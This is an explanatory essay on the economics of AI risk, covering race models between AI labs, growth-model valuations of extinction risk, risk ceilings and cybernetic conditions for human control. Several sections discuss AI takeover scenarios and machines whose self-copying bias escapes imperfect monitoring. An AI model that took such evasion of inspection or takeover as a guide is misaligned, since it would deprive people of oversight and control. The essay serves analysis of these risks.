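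### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in the 2010s, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extended it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

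Suppose two teams know that one leads the other by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. It gains from doing so if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), its payoff from losing. The safest the leader can afford to be is therefore

s = Δ/e.

If the lead is 0.3 and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the chance is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

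Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams to a race can increase the danger. Letting teams know how close their rivals are can also increase it, because it gives them more reason to cut corners on safety. A windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profits, could reduce the danger by making losing the race less bad for them.

### Dividing money between speed and safety

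In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm whoever causes it. The equations below are a simplified illustration and do not come from their paper, but they reproduce its main results.

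Suppose n firms share a fixed pool of money equally. Each spends a share d of its money on speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes doom with probability d. Winning safely is worth V, and doom costs every firm L. When all firms choose the same d, the arrival of AGI is worth on average

A = V(1 − d)/n − Ld

to each of them. A firm has only a 1/n chance of the prize but bears the full loss from doom. Working out each firm's best reply to the others gives

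2(V + L)d = V − qA,

where q is today's value of £1 received when AGI arrives, so it is close to 1 if AGI is coming soon. Let V be 100, L be 50 and the discount rate be 5% a year, and suppose AGI would take eight months on average if all the money went on speed.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5.6 years | 82 |
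| 2 | 26% | 2.5 years | 24 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.0 years | 0 |
| 8 | 36% | 1.8 years | −10 |

The pool of money is the same in every row. A single firm has no rivals, so it speeds up only to get the prize sooner. With more firms, each can also gain by speeding up to take the prize from the others, but when they all do this, the only effect is that AGI arrives earlier and more dangerously.

The critical number of firms, at which A is zero, is here 2 + V/L, or 4. Above that number, every firm would prefer that AGI never arrived, yet all keep racing. If one of eight firms gave up, it would still face a chance of doom of about 36% but have no chance of the prize, so it would expect to lose 18 instead of 10. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, her university's policy school. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar problem in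 a race between two states, where waiting is less valuable because both would share the ruin.

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about doom and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita suggests they may want rules that bind everyone because such rules would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### Why extra money can help or hurt

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous when it is above. In the illustration, more money raises q because AGI arrives sooner. If A is positive, firms want AGI early, but they have less reason to hurry when it is already close, so d falls. If A is negative, firms have been holding back because they want to postpone AGI. They have less reason to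 hold back when it is close, so d rises.

Taking away 90% of every firm's money would raise the chance of doom from 26% to 30% with two firms, leave it unchanged with four, and lower it from 36% to 35% with eight. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both speed and safety.

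One firm can also reduce the risk by committing to go slower. If one of two firms commits to spending 22% on speed instead of 26%, the other does best by spending 25%. The chance of doom falls to 24% and both firms are better off, although the rival gains more. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

These results cover only doom and the firms' own payoffs. Merging all AI developers into one looks best in the table, but whoever ran that firm might have the same kind of power over everyone else as Papazyan's dictators. The illustration also doesn't count what researchers would learn during a delay, even though cutting the two firms' money by 90% would lengthen the average wait from 2.5 years to 22.

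### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer running dangerous systems, so delay does not always help.

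In his main case, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they use for research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The rule is the best one for the labs jointly, which may differ from the one a planner would choose for everyone.

Gan then asks why the labs go so fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Labs would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075 if their only reasons to hurry were impatience and bearing only part of the danger they each create. The rest of the pressure must come from the fear of losing the prize.

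That fear also limits what partial measures can do. If one lab adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still choose its speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race. Labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead, but in practice they publish late and leave things out.

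Gan took the 18 months and the 75%, which are not predictions, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The model therefore estimates how much a rule could achieve if labs race this hard, but cannot show that they will. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the labs choose the research share he assumes.

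### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Politicians and researchers often say that a country has to build AGI because others will if it doesn't. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two fishing villages. Whether each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, depends on how dangerous AGI is.

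Suppose two countries each get 60 if neither races. A country that races alone gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the other gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so it gets 60 on average if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

| Chance of catastrophe (one racing, both racing) | If the other holds back: race or hold back | If the other races: race or hold back |
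|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30% | 80 or 60 | 42 or 16 |
| 50%, 60% | 50 or 60 | 24 or 10 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is what economists call an assurance game, in which each country wants to race only if the other does. Both countries holding back and both racing are equilibria. A government that wrongly believed it was in a prisoner's dilemma would race, its rival would race in response, and the belief would appear to have been right.

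*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the argument that others will build AGI anyway, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Some developers also describe their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because they don't commit the companies to anything.

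In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% but carry a 2% risk of disaster. The firm would continue. If the risk were 4%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stopped too. When each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither goes much beyond the point where both would prefer to stop, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice, find itself alone at the frontier, and stop as well.

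If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped racing, the rival falls behind in the meantime. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. Quick detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. These firms need good inspectors more than they need penalties.

They may also have limited time to use them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. The risk depends on how far their technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, the firms pause if their technology is slightly ahead but race if it is far ahead, where each further step adds less risk. They can therefore pass the point at which they would have been willing to stop.

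Competition can even make firms launch too late. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may delay launching its AI to learn from its rivals' experiments. Premature launches become more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

### Machines that make machines

People might also lose control through competition, without any single catastrophe. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) present a model, first circulated in 2023, of AI in a standard market economy. Firms use machines and a fixed supply of electricity to produce output, which can become either consumption goods or new machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided. The software first makes h copies of the machine, including the software itself, and turns the rest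 of the output into consumption goods.

Suppose there are 100 machines, each lasting one generation, and 100 units of electricity. A machine that gets e units produces 4e/(1 + e), so with one unit each, every machine produces 2. If h is 1, each machine replaces itself and makes one unit of consumption goods. People then get 100 units in total, the most this economy can supply.

If a copying error leaves one machine with h = 1.1 and nobody can tell it from the others, its descendants get as much electricity as any other machine and multiply 10% faster. Their share grows because they make more copies, without any desire to spread. They go from 1% of all machines to half in 48 generations, by the same arithmetic as the AI-run entities that reinvested more than people did.

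People can leave surplus machines switched off but do not know which ones to choose. If every machine puts its copies first, people can consume at most 100(2 − √h)².

| Copies each machine makes first | Machines worth running | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 91 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 63 | 60 |
| 2 | 41 | 34 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

At each stage, machines that make slightly more copies can outgrow the rest. Ely and Szentes prove that when people cannot tell machines apart, the only equilibrium that no new kind of machine can invade is one in which nobody consumes anything.

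### When competition protects people

If buyers know exactly what each machine's software does, competition can prevent this. Suppose electricity costs 1 per unit, and consumption goods and machines with h = 1 each sell for 1. A firm that buys an h = 1 machine and runs it on one unit of electricity spends 2 and earns 2, half from the copy and half from consumption goods. If nobody will pay for machines with h = 1.1, running one costs 1 in electricity and earns only 0.9 from consumption goods, so a firm that cares only about profit will unplug it. But if copies of the h = 1.1 machines also sold for 1, firms would break even on them and the machines would spread.

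Ely and Szentes consider it more realistic that buyers see only an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine made. If the error is never more than a, buyers can be sure that a machine is biased only when its reading is above 1 + a. Even if they destroy all copies made by such machines, a biased machine leaves on average

h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no more than x.

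Suppose a is 0.1 and larger errors are steadily rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 5% too many copies is caught 12.5% of the time and leaves 0.92 surviving copies, so its line dies out. But a machine that makes 1% too many is caught only 0.5% of the time and leaves 1.005, so its line spreads. However accurate the measure is, some bias is small enough to escape it. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the economy's only stable equilibrium is still the one with no consumption.

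Their theorem does not establish how long this takes. The line that leaves 1.005 copies takes about 930 generations to grow from 1% of machines to half, and by then consumption has fallen by less than 1%. If the errors were ten times smaller, the fastest-spreading bias would take about 92,000 generations. Good monitoring could therefore make the process too slow to matter, depending on whether a generation lasts an hour or a year.

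The theorem also relies on the largest errors being extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would be caught 5% of the time. It would leave 0.96 surviving copies on average, so its line would die out.

### Breeders and feral machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests three changes to the model. Rising costs might stop machines multiplying, people might offer machines better contracts, and some machines might multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. The first would probably make little difference, because biased machines outgrow the others in the model even though limited electricity already means that each additional machine adds less output. Contracts would work only if machines wanted something that people could offer, but the machines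 in the model follow a fixed rule. The third change could help people if the biased machines lost out.

A more important assumption is that people cannot rewrite the software. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich challenge it in *The Selfish Machine*, where they reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects natural selection to favour selfish AI. They argue that people choose AI systems with foresight and can select for traits such as obedience, as breeders do with animals, so even a ruthless market would not necessarily favour selfish systems. But they agree that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

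Breeders can select only for traits they can observe, so Ely and Szentes's problem of imperfect measurement would remain. But developers can also correct the software or restore an earlier version, which the firms in the model cannot do. The model becomes more realistic if companies let AI systems build their successors and stop checking the results.

### Who could still intervene

In the race models, the firms control their speed until AGI arrives, and doom is assumed to be permanent, so any attempt to prevent it has to come beforehand. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a government that can limit the number of firms, regulate their resources or set up its own project, and Gan considers a rule that binds every lab. Neither model covers how anyone would get the power to do this, which might require agreement between rival countries.

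Ely and Szentes's model has no government, but people can always unplug machines, so the loss could be reversed at any stage. If a government kept 100 copies of the original machine and gave them all the electricity, consumption would return to 100 within one generation. Putting the original machines back on the market would not be enough, because in the final equilibrium each machine gets only enough electricity to make one copy. The originals would do no better than the rest and would leave nothing for people. No single firm can restore consumption, because it cannot tell which machines to buy. The loss becomes irreversible if nobody has kept the original software, or if machines also take over the supply of electricity.

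A race could speed up this drift, because firms short of time and money may spend less on inspecting their machines. In the example with errors of up to 0.1, measurements ten times more accurate slow the drift about a hundredfold. A firm that cut inspections to keep up with a rival would lose some of that protection, and so would everyone who later bought copies of its machines.

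## Catastrophe as a probability in growth models

In the race models, the harm from a catastrophe is a number that each firm weighs against its own profits. Growth economists ask how large a chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for society as a whole. They usually imagine a planner who decides for the whole population and wants people to be as well off as possible.

Few economists have worked on existential risk, which includes human extinction. Jakub Growiec, an economist, called it a blind spot of growth economics in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024). Andrew Leigh, an Australian government minister and former economics professor, suggested some reasons in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists are used to recessions, wars and floods, after which people rebuild. Their methods suit small changes and risks with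 known odds. Insurers know that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, but there is no comparable record for human extinction.

Leigh adds extinction to the standard measure of welfare with a single extra term:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt.

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, u(c_t) is the utility people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. The hazard rate is the chance per year that S_t drops to 0, given that it is still 1. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving for 40 years.

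S_t has only two values, so it would equal 1, as it does today, if humanity lived on in comfort but no longer decided anything. Leigh would also count a catastrophe that permanently ruled out recovery, but people living comfortably without control might not appear to have anything to recover from.

### How much risk a planner would accept

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this approach to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, and each of those years carries the same small chance that AI kills everyone. A planner chooses how many years to run it.

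Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so the planner runs it. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and the planner never starts. Jones describes both risks as "completely made up".

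As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they value a year of life at more years of consumption. With a 1% risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If we set today's consumption at 1, Jones's assumptions give

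u(c) = 6 + ln c when γ = 1, and u(c) = 7 − 1/c when γ = 2.

In the first case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, without limit. In the second, people get 6 today and could never get more than 7, however rich they became. The planner's decisions are very different:

| Curvature γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
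|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

People with the same γ can also disagree. Suppose γ is 2 and the risk is 1% a year. If someone consumes twice the average, they value a year of life at 13 times their own annual consumption. Another year of AI would cost them 13% of a year's consumption and gain them 10%, so they would refuse it. If someone consumes half the average, they value a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption and would accept even the 2% risk. The planner has to decide how much weight to give each person's view, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine those weights.

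### If AI also made people live longer

In Jones's second model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. AI might also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept.

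| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get that gain. But under Jones's assumptions, ordinary growth would deliver half the gain anyway, so the limit is one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

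Longer lives raise the limit much more because this ceiling doesn't apply to them. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting. A planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk to raise consumption but more risk to lengthen lives. With no discounting and a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the total amount of life, so a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

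This is a serious argument for taking risks, but it compares using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that waiting until safety research has reduced the risk may be better. If waiting ten years cut the risk from 25% to 5%, most people would still get the longer lives, and humanity would be much more likely to survive.

### What prevention would be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that developers will build advanced AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. He used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about this size when they set safety rules.

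If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

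| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also tried ten million random combinations of assumptions, with risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of cases and zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for spending something is therefore fairly strong, but the right amount depends heavily on how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured in these units.

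The calculation also counts only deaths as a loss. If AI took over every important decision but nobody died, preventing this would be worth nothing under Jones's method.

### When the loss is everyone

Estimates of the value of life based on small risks are less reliable for large ones. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% chance of death might not be able to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance. The estimates also come from choices made by people who expect the world to go on after they die. A parent who buys a safer car expects her children to outlive her, but extinction would kill them too. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people see a difference, which could make them more cautious than his planner.

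Another difficulty is how to value the people who would never be born. In some ethical views their absence harms nobody, while in others it is most of the loss from extinction. Discounting can make them almost irrelevant under either view. Leigh points out that a discount rate of 5% a year makes Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

The formulas can also give strange results far from today's conditions. When γ is 2, Jones's formula gives being alive zero utility at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, it implies that life is worse than death, although billions of people live on less and evidently consider their lives worth living. Jones chose the formula to fit how average Americans value their lives, and it may work well for them.

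In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes can make such calculations break down altogether. He was writing about climate change. Suppose a dollar matters ten times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, as it does when γ is 1. Suppose also that consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance of falling to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on. To value a guaranteed dollar in that future, we multiply each chance by how much the dollar would matter:

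1% × 10 + 0.1% × 100 + 0.01% × 1,000 + … = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + …

The sum is infinite, so society should give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst cases. If each step were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, these cases would add only about 0.11.

The first set of chances has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which a fat tail makes the value of future protection infinite. He argued that fat tails arise naturally when people have limited data about how variable the world is, because the data cannot rule out extremes firmly enough. Economists can avoid an infinite answer by assuming a maximum loss, but the answer then depends on the maximum they choose. In the example, the worst cases add 0.3 if consumption can fall no further than a thousandth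 of today's level, and 0.6 if it can fall to a millionth.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society would then pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin, which is not how people behave. He also argued that people can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

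This last argument is reasonable for a problem that develops over decades while governments can still act. It is much weaker for loss of control, because losing control means losing the ability to change course. Nordhaus's other objections still apply. Jones's results do not depend on the theorem, since he assigns extinction a finite loss.

### Waiting to find out

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many industries more productive but might cause a disaster. Society learns more about the danger over time. If the disaster happens, industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back.

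Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it produces a gain of 10 in each of two years. If it is unsafe, adopting it now causes an irreversible net loss of 60. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 on average. Waiting a year to find out whether it is safe, and adopting it only if it is, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though adopting now would be better than never adopting.

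Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt such a technology gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the example, if the system improves so quickly that the second year's gain is 20 and the possible loss is 120, adopting now is worth nothing on average, while waiting is worth 16. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too soon unless a regulator stops them.

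The model's treatment of irreversibility is more useful than a simple chance of extinction, because people can lose the ability to reverse their decisions in some industries but not in others. Waiting to adopt AI helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Some of its dangers may become visible only after many organisations depend on it, when switching back is difficult.

### When losing control is the best outcome

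Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, divide the future into scenarios instead of using one overall risk. They consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, and define four probabilities:

- p1 is the chance that such AI arrives within a given period.
- p2 is the chance that it then takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene.
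- p3 is the chance that, having taken over, it has goals that conflict with human flourishing.
- p4 is the chance that its goals start out well but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

They define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the probability

p(doom) = p1 p2 p3 + p1 p2 (1 − p3) p4.

Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be permanent. They also think explosive growth requires one, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their best scenario, which they call "cornucopia", people have therefore permanently handed over the important decisions to an AI that looks after them well. The planner always prefers this to a world in which people stay in charge and the economy grows at 1.75% a year.

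By Chin and colleagues' definition, humanity would have lost control of its civilisation in this scenario. A low probability of doom is therefore compatible with a high probability of losing control. Multiplying p1 by p2 gives the chance of a takeover in three of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations:

| Scenario | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Chance of takeover | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
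| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 15% |

In the scenario with the lowest chance of doom, people are by far the most likely to lose control. Growiec and Prettner recognise that losing agency could harm people, and list it among the side effects of growth that might gradually add to existential risk. But their utility function contains only consumption, so it places no intrinsic value on people having a say.

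The paper then calculates how much risk the planner would accept. Suppose AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and misaligned AI would kill everyone at once. The planner would accept a 45% chance of misalignment if γ is 1, about 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the calculated probability is 0.0028, or 0.28%.) A planner with γ = 1.5 would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

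These limits are far lower than Jones's when γ is 2, largely because the models differ on the level of consumption at which life becomes worth living. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times this minimum, so people are already almost as well off as they could ever be. If today's consumption were only seven times the minimum, as in Jones's formula, the planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of about 8% instead of 0.001%. Neither minimum is realistic, and the acceptable risk differs almost 7,000-fold between them.

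Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than a planner, to make this decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

### The value of life without control

Suppose the present is worth 100, a future with advanced AI under human control is worth 120, and developing the AI carries a 20% chance of losing control. If life without control is worth x, developing it is worth

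0.8 × 120 + 0.2x = 96 + 0.2x.

This is more than 100 only if x is more than 20. If losing control means extinction, x is 0, the gamble is worth 96, and people should refuse. If it means comfortable dependence on AI, and that is worth 50, the gamble is worth 106 and they should accept. The decision is also sensitive to the chance of losing control:

| Chance of losing control | The gamble pays if life without control is worth | Extinction (0) | Comfortable dependence (50) |
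|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Anything from 0 up | Accept | Accept |
| 20% | More than 20 | Refuse | Accept |
| 30% | More than 53 | Refuse | Refuse |

None of the growth models gives a value for x. If AI took control and doubled everyone's consumption, Jones's formula with γ = 2 would raise utility from 6 to 6.5. On a scale where the present is worth 100, dependence would be worth 108, so losing control would count as an improvement. To get a value of 50, an economist would have to add control to the utility function and decide how much weight to give it.

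In laboratory experiments published in 2014, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that people would give up some expected money to keep a decision in their own hands, which is some evidence that individuals value control. Using this result to value a civilisation's control would be an even larger extrapolation than using the price of small risks to value extinction. Someone who likes making her own choices in an experiment might care much more, or much less, about whether humanity can choose its future.

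The models do not provide the probability of catastrophe either. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of the probability of doom from 0% to almost 100%. Leigh reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The questions covered extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which may exclude comfortable dependence. The answers also do not separate extinction, which has a value of 0 in the models, from outcomes in which people survive.

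### Setting a limit on the risk

A regulator could try to limit the chance of losing control without putting a value on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and studies two promises a regulator might make. The first is a ceiling on the hazard rate, for example 1% a month, and the second is a deadline that limits how far development falls behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival does not overtake. Even with a 1% monthly ceiling, the total risk over 30 months could reach 26%.

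The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's main scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity he assumes, each halving takes about three months even if they use all of the lab's computing power, so they need at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. For any policy to keep both promises, safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

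Gan proposes that the lab first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original development schedule. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a lab that originally needed half its computing power for development would need only an eighth if it started a year late, and it could use the rest for safety.

This plan requires safety research to be at most 21% more productive than the minimum any policy needs. At that level of productivity, if the lab puts all its spare computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in Gan's full-speed case. Customers lose all of the lab's services for the first two years, and 13% of the value of its services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the plan reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%.

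A ceiling still requires an estimate of the hazard rate, and Gan again takes his 75% from the AI Futures Project. He reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, but a regulator could use his figures to work out how much avoiding a loss of control must be worth to justify the plan. The plan reduces the risk by 67 percentage points and gives up 13% of five years' services, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a loss of control is worth more than about a fifth of those services. Almost anyone who values control at all would probably accept that. If the risk at full speed were 1%, and the plan removed all of it for the same loss of services, avoiding a loss of control would have to be worth at least 13 times as much as the five years of services.

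## Cybernetics, viability theory and hazard analysis as alternatives

A regulator who sets a ceiling on risk does not have to put a price on control, but still treats loss of control as a single event with some probability. The ceiling also does not specify what people must be able to do to stay in control. Engineers and mathematicians have studied that question since the 1940s, mostly for machines, and some researchers have recently applied their methods to AI and to humanity as a whole.

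### Having enough responses

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in 1948, and in 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published its best-known principle, the law of requisite variety. The law applies to regulators, which are systems that act to keep certain variables, such as body temperature, within acceptable limits when disturbances would push them out. A regulator can succeed only if it has at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances require.

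Suppose a country wants to keep its people fed and has two ways of responding to trouble.

| Disturbance | If it imports grain | If it ploughs up pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Drought at home | Fed | Hungry |
| Crop disease at home | Fed | Hungry |
| Blockade | Hungry | Fed |
| Worldwide crop failure | Hungry | Hungry |

Two responses are enough for the first three disturbances, because importing grain deals with both drought and disease. Neither response helps in a worldwide crop failure, so the country needs a third, such as a grain reserve. The law resembles Tinbergen's rule, except that Ashby counted the things that can go wrong rather than a government's goals.

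Ashby also showed how the number of responses available to a regulator limits its control. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with r responses to d disturbances leaves at least d/r different outcomes. With three responses to twelve disturbances, for example, it cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four.

Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system could do, which they call its intrinsic variety, and what it will do, its effective variety. An army may have enough troops to stop an attack but have them in the wrong place. A system can also respond too rarely, like a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year or a democracy that holds elections too far apart. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. If people could switch off every AI system but never would, that ability would not help them stay in control.

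### Four conditions for humanity

Requisite variety is one of four conditions that Chin and colleagues consider necessary for control. The controller must also be able to set and reset goals, have a working control loop, and use subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with its own. If any of the four conditions fails, the controller loses some control. Chin and colleagues apply each condition to humanity.

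Humanity could stop setting its own goals if enough people came to believe that AI should succeed it. Some writers already argue that it should, and in 2015 there was an attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, that would worship an AI, but such movements are small. Chin and colleagues recommend that humanity keep changing its goals slowly, and suggest that the slowness of the United Nations may help with this.

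War raises a concern about the control loop. Armies have reportedly used autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine. Earlier weapons changed what armies could do, but AI may also affect what they decide to do. In a 1970 theorem, Roger Conant and Ashby argued that good decisions require a good model of the thing being controlled. A commander who relies on an AI system's model may not know where it is wrong.

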